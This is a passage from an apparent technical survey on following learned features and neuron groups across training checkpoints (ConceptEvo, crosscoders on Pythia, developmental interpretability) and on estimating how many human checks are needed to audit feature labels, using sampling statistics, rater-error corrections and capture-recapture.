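Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and each sum runs over three randomly chosen neurons *r*. The first term grows when paired neurons have similar positions, and the others grow when random neurons have different ones.

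The program links checkpoints by running the same photographs through each network, because a neuron in a half-trained network has no partner in the base model. On one graphics processor, steps 1 to 3 took less than 30 minutes and step 4 took less than three hours, and these steps run only once. Step 5 took about an hour for each new network. One epoch of training (a full pass through the training images) took 1.56 hours for ConvNeXt, a modern image classifier, so the program can keep up with training. NeuroCartography, which builds a separate map at each epoch, is harder to use for following groups because its car neurons moved to different parts of the map from one epoch to the next.

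The map depends on the top 10 images, so a neuron could change its weaker responses without moving. A polysemantic neuron lies between its concepts and may end up next to neurons unrelated to any of them. The method also needs a trained network before the first checkpoint arrives. Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) point out in *Concept-Monitor* that changing the base model or image set requires rebuilding the map, and that people still have to describe the neurons.

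### Which changes matter for a prediction

Thousands of neurons may move between two checkpoints, and a rater needs to know which ones to look at again. Park and colleagues rank them by how much their changes affect a particular class. For an image *x*, they estimate how the change in neuron *n* between epochs *t* and *t*′ affects the score of the class:

*S*ₙ(*x*) = (gradient of the class score at *t*) · (activation at *t*′ − activation at *t*)

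The importance of the change is the share of the class's images for which *S*ₙ is positive. The change from orange circles to hands had an importance of 0.92 for the class "bow tie", so it pushed the prediction in the right direction for 92% of bow tie images. Other important changes for this class led to necks and faces. Over 70% of the bow tie photographs showed a person wearing one, which explains the pattern. The pattern may still be worth correcting, because a network that relies on hands and faces could miss a bow tie in a shop window.

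Park and colleagues tested the ranking by setting neurons in a later network back to their earlier activations. They chose the epochs at which training accuracy was closest to 25%, 50% and 75%, which for VGG-16 were epochs 5, 21 and 207. In each layer, they sorted the neurons into four equal bins by importance. They then ran the later network with one bin reverted, and averaged the drop in accuracy over layers and over 100 random classes.

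Reverting the most important quarter of neurons reduced accuracy most in all three networks tested. Reverting a random quarter reduced accuracy less than reverting the second most important quarter, but more than reverting the third. Reverting the least important quarter sometimes raised accuracy on the class, so some of what a network learns may make it less accurate on a particular class. The experiment supports the ranking for large sets of neurons, but a single neuron's score could still be wrong. Calculating the scores took 37 minutes on average, which is fast enough to use them to decide which neurons a rater should see first.

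### Signs that training is failing

The map can also show that training has gone wrong. Park and colleagues used differential entropy to measure how widely the neurons were spread across a two-dimensional version of the map. Higher values mean more diverse concepts, and values can be negative.

| Network | Learning rate | Concept diversity (epoch in brackets) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | normal | 1.10 (0), 1.90 (5), 2.06 (21), 2.09 (207) |
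| VGG-16 | 5 times normal | 1.89 (3), 1.48 (12), −1.80 (13), −1.80 (14) |
| ConvNeXt | 5 times normal | 1.83 (13), 1.64 (14), 1.59 (15), 1.52 (16) |
| InceptionV3 | 33 times normal | 1.82 (4), 1.32 (70), 1.54 (71), 1.80 (100) |

In the VGG-16 network with the high learning rate, diversity was already falling before accuracy reached zero. Almost all neurons in its last convolutional layer ended up responding to backgrounds, and 40 more epochs did not bring the lost concepts back. InceptionV3 recovered within a few epochs. Park and colleagues suggest stopping training when the damage is severe, but the numbers do not provide a simple cut-off, since InceptionV3 recovered from 1.32 and they considered the ConvNeXt network, at 1.52, unlikely to recover.

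Khan and colleagues found a similar lack of diversity in a network trained with too high a learning rate. Its final accuracy was only 3%, so the accuracy curve would have revealed the problem too. The map is more useful when accuracy still looks good. Park and colleagues removed dropout from VGG-16 to make it memorise its training images. While training accuracy rose from about 50% to 75%, its neurons moved 39% less than those of the normal network. In ConvNeXt, the difference was less than 5%, so slow movement is only a weak sign of memorisation.

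### One list of features for many checkpoints

The usual way to follow a feature from one checkpoint to the next is to train a crosscoder. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to compare layers and models. In this method, a feature is the same in two places if it is active on the same inputs, even if its direction differs. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to checkpoints.

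For an input *x*, let *a*ₜ(*x*) be the network's activations at checkpoint *t*. The crosscoder combines the activations from all checkpoints into one list of feature strengths *f*(*x*), then uses this list to reconstruct each checkpoint separately:

*f*(*x*) = σ(Σₜ *E*ₜ*a*ₜ(*x*) + *b*)

*â*ₜ(*x*) = *D*ₜ*f*(*x*) + *c*ₜ

Here σ sets weak values to zero, unlike the σ in ConceptEvo's formula. *E*ₜ contains the encoder weights, *b* and *c*ₜ are constants learned in training, and *D*ₜ has one column **d**ᵢₜ for each feature *i*, which gives the feature's direction and size at checkpoint *t*. Training minimises

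Σₜ ‖*a*ₜ(*x*) − *â*ₜ(*x*)‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(*f*ᵢ(*x*) ‖**d**ᵢₜ‖)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, with weight λ, that encourages the crosscoder to use few features. The function Ω grows with a feature's contribution.

The decoder norm ‖**d**ᵢₜ‖ shows how strong the feature is at each checkpoint, because *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the same at every checkpoint and only the column **d**ᵢₜ can differ. Suppose *f*ᵢ(*x*) = 5 for the "dog" feature on a dog photograph, and the feature contributes (0, 0, 0) to the activations at the start of training, (1.6, 0, 1.2) in the middle and (4, 0, 3) at the end. Dividing by 5 gives the columns (0, 0, 0), (0.32, 0, 0.24) and (0.8, 0, 0.6), with norms of 0, 0.4 and 1. A longer column for the first checkpoint would add reconstruction error and increase the penalty, so training the decoder shrinks it.

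Ge and colleagues checked this with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a checkpoint's activations whether a feature is active. The probe's error tended to be smaller when the norm was larger, with an average correlation of −0.87. Changes in a feature's norm are meaningful, but comparing one feature's norm with another's is not very informative, because doubling *f*ᵢ and halving all its columns would leave the reconstruction and the penalty unchanged.

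Because *f*ᵢ is shared, a crosscoder feature has essentially one response throughout training. If a neuron switches from responding to orange circles to responding to hands, a crosscoder would tend to show one feature fading and another growing, while ConceptEvo would show the neuron moving. A crosscoder label is therefore more durable, but it may outlast the feature's role in the network. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) cautions that crosscoder features only approximate the features the network has learned.

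A crosscoder also can compare only checkpoints that already exist, so a developer who wants to check groups during training would have to retrain or extend it for each new checkpoint. The compute required grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

### The turn around step 1,000

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000, and chose 20 from before step 10,000 to see the early changes in detail.

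Some features were present in the randomly initialised network, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, or 0.7% of the way through training. Feature directions also changed drastically at that point, and most ended up nearly at right angles to their earlier directions. They then rotated more slowly and stayed recognisably similar until the end of training.

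Before the turn, the models mainly learned how often each word and each pair of neighbouring words occurs. Their prediction error approached the lowest value possible with those statistics alone. A rater who inspects a checkpoint from this period may therefore find few learned concepts, even though the model's predictions are improving quickly.

Most features that emerged during training were present in over 60% of the checkpoints. The checkpoints are unevenly spaced, so 60% of them do not necessarily cover 60% of training. A feature present only in the first 20 of the 32 checkpoints would qualify but disappear before step 10,000. However, 11 checkpoints come before step 1,000, so a feature that forms at that step can be present in at most 21, or 66%, and must last almost to the end to exceed 60%. Ge and colleagues counted a feature as present when its decoder norm exceeded 0.3, and another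 threshold would give somewhat different lifetimes.

Evidence from another part of the network points to the same period. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied the unembedding, the table of weights that turns a language model's last internal state into a score for each possible next token. It fitted a crosscoder to these weights instead of to activations. In three Pythia models, the unembedding reorganised most between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4–1.1% of the way through training. In Pythia-160M, all 35 word categories tested, such as nouns for animals, became recognisable from the weights by step 1,000.

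### What a label from the first 1% is worth

The first 1% of Pythia's training ends at step 1,430, shortly after the turn. A label from before step 1,000 may describe a feature of the random network that will soon fade. If the label is attached to a direction, that direction will probably represent something else by step 2,000. A correction that ties "dog" to the old direction could then keep that direction fixed even though the network no longer uses it for dogs.

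Labels that describe what a feature responds to stay accurate for longer than labels that depend on its direction. Stecher and colleagues matched features by their activity on the same text. For the long-lived features, activity at step 1,000 was already highly correlated with activity at the end of training, but directions were still close to random relative to their final ones. Giving the final features their directions from step 1,000 raised prediction error by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 nats in Pythia-410M, slightly more than the 0.90 and 0.52 nats from removing the features entirely. The study used a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, which could account for part of the difference in direction, but Ge and colleagues found a similar rotation with a crosscoder.

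These results concern a selected set of about 50 features in each model. Most features present at step 1,000 did not last, but those that responded broadly were much more likely to. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the features in the broadest quarter survived to the end, compared with 0.6% in the narrowest. A rater who can label only a few features early would therefore do better to choose broad ones. A simple program using six properties of features' activity at step 1,000 could rank a future long-lived feature above another feature about 80% of the time.

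About a third of the long-lived features were already weakly active at step 0, which is another reason to compare early groups with the untrained network.

### From single tokens to categories

A label can stay correct while the feature stops mattering. To detect this, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured when each feature affects performance on a task. Their tasks involved subject–verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are". They defined the model's error margin as

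*m* = log *p*(wrong word) − log *p*(right word)

A feature's indirect effect, IE, is the increase in *m* when the feature is switched off. If *m* rises from −2 to −0.5, for example, the effect is 1.5, and the feature was helping the model to choose the right word. Testing every feature would be slow, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients. The relative indirect effect at checkpoint *c* is

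RelIE_*c* = |IE_*c*| / Σ |IE|

where the sum runs over all the checkpoints in the comparison. It shows how a feature's influence is distributed over training. The table gives examples from Pythia-1B at three checkpoints, after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training text. The first two are 0.35% and 1.4% of the way through training.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
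|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for particular tokens mattered most early in training, and features for grammatical categories became more important later. Accuracy on the tasks levelled off after about 4 billion tokens, but the features the model used for them kept changing. In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, features for a single language gave way to shared ones, such as a feature for the concept "boss" in five languages. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, even at the end of training.

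This means good performance is no reason for raters to stop checking. If they approved the "-ans" feature after 1 billion training tokens, their approval is weak evidence of how the finished model handles plurals.

RelIE has to be read together with the size of the effect, because a feature with an effect of 0.001 at one checkpoint and zero elsewhere gets the maximum score of 1. Bayazit and colleagues therefore first selected the features with the largest effects. Because RelIE uses absolute values, it also doesn't show whether a feature helped or harmed performance. People described the features by looking at the text that activated them most strongly, and Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that features from very early checkpoints are harder to interpret.

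Ge and colleagues also found that simpler features tended to arise before more complex ones. Features that respond to whatever follows a particular token arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Features that detect a repeated sequence, and so help to predict how it continues, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. There are many exceptions, since a language model's complexity ratings for 100 random features had a correlation of only 0.31 with when those features peaked.

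### Matching separately trained autoencoders

Researchers have also matched features across checkpoints without a crosscoder, by training a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint of Pythia-70M. Stecher and colleagues did the same with two larger models, counting two features as a match if their activations had a correlation of at least 0.5. This method suits optional supervision because a developer can process each checkpoint as it arrives.

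He et al. consider such matching error-prone because an autoencoder's features depend partly on its random seed. When a feature has no match, the network may have lost it, or the new autoencoder may have failed to find it. Successful matches for other features do not resolve this uncertainty, because those features may be the ones that any autoencoder would find.

To separate the two explanations, a developer can first train two autoencoders on the same checkpoint and match their features. Suppose, for illustration, that 42% of features match between these two autoencoders and 35% match between that checkpoint and the next. Most of the missing matches would then come from the autoencoders, and only the further drop from 42% to 35% would suggest that the network had changed. If people rely on a feature's label, it would be worth training several autoencoders per checkpoint and treating the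 feature as lost only if it appears in none of them.

Another shortcut is to train one autoencoder on the final checkpoint and apply it to earlier ones. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) did this for Pythia-12B and found that fewer than 3% of labelled concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share later rose in large jumps, with a temporary fall between steps 20,000 and 30,000. These results are hard to interpret because the direction that represents a concept can rotate during training. An autoencoder trained on the final direction for "dog" will miss the concept when an earlier checkpoint represents it in a different direction, so some concepts may have been present before the autoencoder detected them.

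Crosscoders have a related weakness, since their results depend on which checkpoints they include. In He and colleagues' main Pythia-1B crosscoder, 24% of features peaked early and decayed. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the figure fell to 0.02%.

### What settles early

Several results suggest that the broad arrangement of concepts settles before the details do. Khan and colleagues followed neurons in ResNet-18, an image classifier, as it learned to recognise scenes. Their program labels each neuron, then places it on a map according to the meanings of the words that fit it best. After the first epoch, neurons in the last layers clustered around textures and patterns. They then spread out and mostly stayed close to their new concepts. Two of the three tracked neurons kept their positions for the last 30 of 40 epochs, so they settled within the first quarter of training,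 far later than Pythia's turn at 0.7% of training.

*Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* found that the relationships between concepts formed well before the neurons that carry them settled. It identified a set of neurons for each concept by testing how well each neuron's activation distinguished sentences about the concept from other sentences. By around step 4,000, or 2.8% of training, the overlaps between these sets agreed well with people's judgements of similarity. At the end of training, the correlation was 0.79 in the largest model, close to the 0.84 between people. But until about step 36,000, a quarter of the way through, the set of neurons for each concept changed considerably from one tested checkpoint to the next.

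So a rater at step 4,000 could reasonably approve the statement "this network treats dogs and cats as similar", but would need to recheck a list of the neurons that represent dogs later in training. The study tested no checkpoints between steps 4,000 and 36,000, so that list may have stopped changing well before step 36,000.

A group that stays the same across checkpoints may still be easy to change. If networks lose flexibility early, as research on critical learning periods suggests, corrections should come early too. One VGG-16 network never regained its concepts, which is consistent with an early loss of flexibility, although its high learning rate may have kept causing damage. InceptionV3's recovery shows that a network can sometimes repair a large loss of concepts late in training.

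Early differences can also disappear without any correction. He and colleagues trained small language models that differed only in how fast the unembedding learned. After 0.27 billion tokens, the fastest version's prediction error was 2.08 nats lower than the slowest's. When training ended at 10 billion tokens, all versions were within 0.06 nats of one another. A developer could test whether early correction is worth the effort by applying the same correction at several checkpoints of one training run and comparing the finished networks.

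### Transitions that show when to look

If groups form in sudden bursts, people could inspect the network after each burst and skip the checkpoints in between. Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms during training, often by looking for sudden changes like these. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023), Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues propose to detect when the structure changes and which weights are involved, so that researchers know when and where to apply other tools. In the best case, developers could then prevent a dangerous capability from forming or stop the training run.

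The main measure is the local learning coefficient, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a classic example of this approach. It comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many different weight settings work equally well. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose error is within ε of the current minimum. For small ε, roughly,

*V*(ε) ∝ ε^λ

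where λ is the coefficient. If λ is 1, halving the tolerance ε halves the volume. If λ is 10, it divides the volume by about 1,000. A higher λ therefore means that the weights have to be set more precisely, which suggests a more complex solution. A sudden change in λ can indicate that the network has reorganised, even if its accuracy has barely changed. Daniel Murfet, one of the proposal's authors, describes accuracy as a lagging sign of such transitions. But λ does not identify the concept that has formed, so someone still has to inspect the groups.

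Hoogland and colleagues list ways the approach could fail. Few important structures may form in transitions, or transitions may be so frequent that there is no quiet period between them. A transition may also involve most of the network, in which case people would have to inspect everything again. Ge and colleagues found both abrupt and gradual features, so a checker who looked only after transitions would probably miss some of the gradual ones. The theory describes an idealised form of learning, and its relation to ordinary training is not fully understood.

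In the meantime, simpler signals are available, such as the two that Bayazit and colleagues used to choose their checkpoints. These were task accuracy and the similarity of the middle layer's activations between checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, both changed sharply between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. Activations are the better signal early on, because outputs can lag behind them. He and colleagues found that a simple probe could detect whether a subject was singular or plural from Pythia-6.9B's internal state at step 512, when the model's choice of verb was still at chance. An intervention at that point might have no effect on the answer even though the group already carries the information.

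### When to check and recheck

For a training run like Pythia's, the evidence supports a schedule along these lines:

| Point in training | What to check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | A small sample of groups | Shows how coherent groups look without any learning |
| Steps 2,000–4,000 (1–3%) | First labels, starting with broad groups | Directions have turned, and broad features are more likely to last |
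| About step 10,000 (7%) | New groups, and labels already in use | More complex features are starting to form |
| About step 36,000 (25%) | The members of each labelled group | The neurons for each concept have become more stable |
| End of training | All important labels, with interventions | Features change even after accuracy levels off |

Checkers should wait until after the turn to assign the first labels, because a label attached to a direction before then would be out of date almost immediately. If they waited much longer, they would have more groups to inspect, and the network might be less flexible. Within a checkpoint, it may make sense to start with the earliest layers. *LatentLens* (2026) examined how a language model learns to use input from an image model. After 8% of training, 67% of the image information in the first two layers was interpretable, compared with 17% in deeper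 layers.

These percentages are not a reliable guide for other networks. In OLMo-2-7B, the strongest reorganisation of the unembedding came 1–3% of the way through the main training phase and was not clearly distinguishable from chance. In the small models of He and colleagues, a faster learning rate for the unembedding made its features peak earlier. A developer can instead save frequent checkpoints early in training, compare the activations of neighbouring ones, and schedule the first labels for when the rapid change subsides. For image classifiers, choosing checkpoints by accuracy is better than spacing them equally. ConvNeXt reached about 25% training accuracy by epoch 1 and 50% by epoch 3, but did not reach 75% until epoch 96.

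Rechecking a group can take much less human work than checking it the first time, because many human judgements don't depend on the network. If raters have labelled which of 1,000 photographs show a dog, those labels still apply at every checkpoint. A program can run the new checkpoint on the same photographs and recalculate how well the group matches the labels. It should also add some photographs that activate the group now but didn't before, since the old set may not show that a dog group has begun to respond to wolves. People then need to judge only the new photographs and the groups whose match has become worse.

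A sharp change in activations, a loss of concept diversity, or a change in the training data or learning rate is a good reason to recheck the groups outside the normal schedule. Any group that people have corrected also needs to be checked at the next checkpoint, because further training may undo the correction or move the concept to other neurons.

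## How many human checks are needed

Even if people later recheck only the groups that have changed, someone has to check each group a first time. The work this takes is

hours = groups × checkpoints × raters × minutes per check ÷ 60

### Checking every group

The largest crosscoder that Ge and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had 98,304 features and covered 32 checkpoints. If we treat each feature as a separate group, and three raters each spend a minute on it at every checkpoint, the checks would take 98,304 × 32 × 3 minutes, or about 157,000 hours. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 79 years. Much of this work would be on early checkpoints, because 20 of the 32 fall in the first 7% of training.

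Three rater-minutes per group is realistic for a simple check. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *Beyond Top Activations*, used two raters, each viewing 90 images, to score each label. At one second per image, that takes three minutes in total. Each label cost 72 cents, so checking 98,304 features once at that price would cost about $71,000.

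All checkpoints share a crosscoder feature's response, so raters could check it once instead of 32 times. Checking every feature once would take about 4,900 hours. Sorting the features into groups of ten and checking each group together would reduce the number of checks to a tenth, but each check would take longer.

A program can also leave out features that are rarely active. Stecher and colleagues counted a feature only if it was active on at least 0.5% of the text positions in their sample. In four layers of Pythia-160M, 2,408 features met this condition at the end of training, and three raters could check them all in about 120 hours. But the rare features this excludes may include the ones people most want to find.

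Larger models have much longer lists. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. About 7% of those features were dead (never active), so raters could skip them. Without countermeasures, the share of dead features can reach 90% in large autoencoders.

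Covering a whole model takes many autoencoders. For Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind (2024) trained more than 400 on two language models, with over 30 million features in total. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of five newer models. The largest has 62 layers, so using one autoencoder with 262,144 features at each of three places per layer gives 48.8 million features. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers every layer of smaller models. Its larger autoencoders for the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B have 5.5 million features in total.

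The table shows the time needed to check each list once, at three rater-minutes per feature.

| Features | Number | Hours | Years for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, one layer | 98,304 | 4,900 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, all layers | 5.5 million | 275,000 | 138 |
| GPT-4, one autoencoder | 16 million | 800,000 | 400 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, one layer | 34 million | 1.7 million | 850 |
| Gemma 3 27B, all layers | 48.8 million | 2.4 million | 1,200 |

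These numbers overstate how many different concepts there are. When McDougall and colleagues combined features from several layers, they found some that represented more or less the same concept, so grouping across layers would save work.

Long lists of features are also becoming easier to produce. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire, describes how to train an autoencoder with 1,048,576 features on a single graphics processor. But longer lists aren't always better. He, Wang and colleagues found that, for the outputs of attention layers, autoencoders with 65,000 features restored the model's performance less reliably than those with 16,000. They suggest that the larger autoencoders split stable features into finer, less consistent pieces. A rater would then have four times as many features to check and might learn less from each.

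### Checking a random sample

People don't have to check every group to find out roughly how many are wrong. They first have to decide what counts as wrong, for instance a group that fails an intruder test. If a share *e* of all groups are wrong and a program picks *n* of them at random, the chance that none of the *n* is wrong is

(1 − *e*)^*n*

If 1% or more of all groups are wrong, the chance that 299 randomly chosen groups contain no error is at most 0.99^299, or just under 5%. So if we check 299 randomly chosen groups and find no error, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all groups are wrong.

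The number of checks needed depends on how strict the error limit is, and hardly on the size of the dictionary. At three rater-minutes per group, 299 checks take 15 hours, whether the dictionary has 98,304 features or 34 million. To show that fewer than 0.1% of groups are wrong, raters would need 2,995 checks without an error.

A single error among the 299 groups raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. A team that wants to allow for one error has to plan for 473 checks from the start. It can't keep adding groups until the result looks good, because that would give it several chances to pass by luck.

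Each checkpoint with its own grouping needs its own sample. For 32 checkpoints, 299 checks each would take about 480 hours. But every sample has up to a 5% chance of showing no errors when 1% of the groups are wrong, and over 32 samples these chances add up. To keep the chance of this happening at any checkpoint below 5%, the team would need 643 checks per checkpoint, or about 1,000 hours in total.

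### When raters make mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that every verdict is right. In the 2025 study, Oikarinen and colleagues found that raters made errors about 13% of the time when they judged whether an image showed a clear concept, such as a lizard. Judging a whole group is a different task, so 13% is only a stand-in for its error rate.

If raters are wrong 13% of the time in either direction, they will reject about 39 of 299 groups even when all the groups are sound. A clean sample is then practically impossible. The share of groups that raters reject, *q*, depends on the true share of wrong groups, *e*:

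*q* = 0.87*e* + 0.13(1 − *e*)

Solving for *e* gives a correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

*e* = (*q* − 0.13) / 0.74

If 1% of groups are wrong, raters will reject 13.74% of them. Almost all of these rejections are false alarms, so the auditors have to detect a small difference between 13% and 13.74%. To estimate *e* to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, they need

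*n* = 1.96² × *q*(1 − *q*) / (0.74² × 0.01²) ≈ 8,300

With perfect raters, about 380 checks would be enough. With imperfect raters, even after 8,300 checks we could conclude only that the true rate is probably between 0 and 2%. Halving the margin would take about 33,000 checks, a third of the 98,304 features.

Several raters per group can help if their mistakes are independent. The next table shows how many groups and verdicts a majority vote requires for the same margin of one percentage point. It includes the 23% error rate from the later version of the study.

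| Error rate | Raters per group | Groups | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1 | 8,300 | 8,300 |
| 13% | 3 | 2,400 | 7,300 |
| 13% | 5 | 1,100 | 5,500 |
| 23% | 1 | 23,700 | 23,700 |
| 23% | 3 | 8,700 | 26,200 |

The correction also requires the auditors to know the raters' error rate very precisely. If they assume that raters are wrong 13% of the time and the real figure is 14%, a true rate of 1% will look like 2.3%. If the real figure is 12%, the estimate will be below zero. The auditors could measure the false-alarm rate by mixing in groups they know to be sound, but they would need about 4,300 verdicts on such groups to measure it to within one percentage point.

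Having an expert carefully review every rejected group takes much less work. If the expert is always right, the review removes the false alarms, and the only remaining mistakes are the 13% of wrong groups that the first rater approved. If 1% of groups are wrong, the expert will confirm errors in about 0.87% of the sample, and dividing by 0.87 gives the true rate. This takes about 440 quick checks and 60 careful reviews for the same margin of one point. The estimate is also less sensitive to the assumed error rate. If first raters miss 20% of wrong groups instead of 13%, it changes only from 1% to 0.92%.

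The same method makes the simple limit usable again. In a sample of 343 groups, an expert would have to review the rejected ones, about 45. If the expert finds none of them wrong, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all groups are wrong.

### A rare bad group

An audit can show that most groups are sound and still miss a dangerous one. If one feature among 98,304 represents something dangerous, a random sample of 299 has about a 0.3% chance (299/98,304) of including it. Raters would have to check 95% of the list to have a 95% chance of including it.

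Repeating the audit helps only a little. Drawing a new sample at each of 32 checkpoints gives about a 9% chance of including that feature at least once, assuming its fault is visible every time. A problem that affects more features is easier to find. If 98 features (0.1% of the list) are bad, one sample of 299 has a 26% chance of including at least one of them.

A limit of 1% also allows many bad groups, up to 983 features in the Pythia crosscoder and 340,000 in the largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the bad groups do, since one feature for deceiving users may do more harm than a thousand vague groupings of punctuation.

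### Reviewers who choose what to check

Under optional supervision, people choose which groups to look at, and they will probably choose readable ones or ones related to their interests. This is not a random sample, so the limits above do not apply. If 5% of all groups were wrong but only 0.5% of the readable ones were, reviewers who checked 299 readable groups would find no errors about 22% of the time. Reviewers who found none and treated their groups as a random sample would conclude that fewer than 1% of all groups are wrong, when the true share is 5%.

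The readable features may also be the ones that matter least, as they were in Stecher and colleagues' test on Pythia-160M.

Checking is also optional. If there is a 10% chance that someone opens a given bad group, and an 87% chance that this person recognises the problem, the group has an 8.7% chance of being caught. Developers should therefore record whether a person approved a group or nobody opened it, so that a lack of complaints isn't mistaken for approval.

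A small random audit can show how much the reviewers have missed. Biologists use a similar method, capture–recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches. Suppose reviewers have found 200 bad groups by browsing. A random audit then finds 10 bad groups, 4 of which were already among the 200. The reviewers seem to have found four in ten, so the estimated total is

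200 × 10 / 4 = 500

About 300 bad groups would remain. This estimate is rough because the overlap is only four, and it assumes that every verdict is right.

Using two sets of freely chosen checks instead would be risky. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) explains that capture-recapture estimates often assume no association between the two sources, an assumption that is often questionable. Two reviewers who both prefer readable groups will find many of the same errors. The large overlap would suggest that few errors remain, even if neither reviewer has looked at the obscure groups. A random audit avoids this problem because its choices do not depend on what anyone finds interesting.

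### Random, risk-based and change-triggered checks

A developer can also have a program choose the groups. Three ways of choosing serve different purposes:

| Choice of groups | Main use | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Estimating the share of wrong groups | Any particular rare group |
| By risk | Finding expected kinds of problem | Problems that the risk score does not reflect |
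| After a change | Keeping earlier approvals up to date | Groups that were wrong from the start |

Risk-based selection can greatly reduce the work when people know which behaviour they are worried about. Ge and colleagues ranked the 98,304 Pythia features by their estimated effect on three simple language tasks, such as choosing the right verb in "The teachers near the desk are". A few dozen features were enough to disrupt or recover the model's performance on each task. Three raters could check 50 features in two and a half hours. But the most influential features changed during training, so a program would have to repeat the ranking at later checkpoints. The method also needs a task to measure, and people may not have one for a problem they haven't thought of.

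Predicting early which features will matter is harder. Stecher and colleagues' program was supposed to find 37 long-lived features, but only 4 of them were among the 37 it ranked highest at step 1,000. Its success rate was 10.8%, compared with 1.2% for random choice, and a rater choosing features at random would need to check about 345 to find four. But a rater who relied on the program's list would have missed the other 33 long-lived features.

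Risk-based checks can also provide an overall error rate if every group has a known chance of selection above zero. The correction is the same as in importance sampling of images, which *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) also calls for: each wrong group counts as one divided by its chance of selection. For example, a program might check 10% of 5,000 high-risk groups and 0.2% of the other 93,304, which makes about 690 checks. If raters find 20 wrong groups in the first set and one in the second, the estimated total is

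20 / 0.10 + 1 / 0.002 = 700

or 0.7% of all groups. Most of this estimate comes from a single low-risk group, so it is very uncertain. A developer who cares about the overall rate has to spend more checks on groups that look safe.

Change-triggered checks save the most work late in training. According to Stecher and colleagues, the rate at which new features appear falls about 40-fold over the first 1% of training and roughly another 10-fold over the rest. If checking new features took 400 hours per 1,000 steps at the start, it would take about 10 hours after the first 1% and about one hour at the end. Early in training, these checks may save no work. Most feature directions in Ge and colleagues' crosscoder turned sharply around step 1,000, so a program that flagged changes in direction would have sent most features to the raters at once.

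A trigger can also miss slow changes. Suppose a program flags a group for a new check whenever the group loses more than 20% of its top-activating examples between consecutive checkpoints. A group that loses 10% each time would never be flagged, but after ten checkpoints only about 35% of its original examples would remain. Comparing each group with the version a person last approved would avoid this.

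### Repairing groups by comparing pairs

When a check reveals a bad group, someone has to decide where its members belong. One simple method is to show a person two features and ask whether they belong together. Theorists have studied how many such questions it takes to sort *n* items into *k* groups.

Without other information, a program can take the items one at a time and ask a person whether each belongs with a member of each group found so far. A "yes" puts the item in that group, and if every answer is "no", the item starts a new group. Each item needs at most *k* questions, where *k* is the number of groups, so *n* items need at most *nk*. *Query Complexity of Clustering with Side Information* (2017), by Arya Mazumdar and Barna Saha, gives a matching lower bound, so no method can do better by more than a constant factor. This is because a "no" rules out only one group, and most items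 have to be ruled out of many.

Sorting 1,000 features into 20 groups takes at most 20,000 questions, compared with 499,500 if a person judged every pair of features. At ten seconds each, 20,000 questions take about 56 hours. For 98,304 features in 1,000 groups, the maximum is about 98 million questions, which is far too many for people to answer.

A program's own measure of similarity can reduce the number. If groups are well separated, people need to answer only enough questions to establish some members of each group, and the program can place the remaining items by comparing them with those members. *Clustering with Same-Cluster Queries* (2016), by Hassan Ashtiani and colleagues, is an early study of such questions. Mazumdar and Saha's bound with similarity information is on the order of the smaller of

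*nk* and *k*² log *n* / *H*²

Here *H*² measures how much the similarity scores of pairs within a group differ from those of pairs in different groups. It is 0 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. The next table gives the bound for 1,000 features in 20 groups, using a program that labels each pair either "similar" or "different". The bound leaves out a constant factor, so the numbers show only the rough scale.

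| Same-group pairs called similar | Different-group pairs called similar | *H*² | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.80 | 3,400 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.40 | 6,900 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.02 | 20,000 (no saving) |

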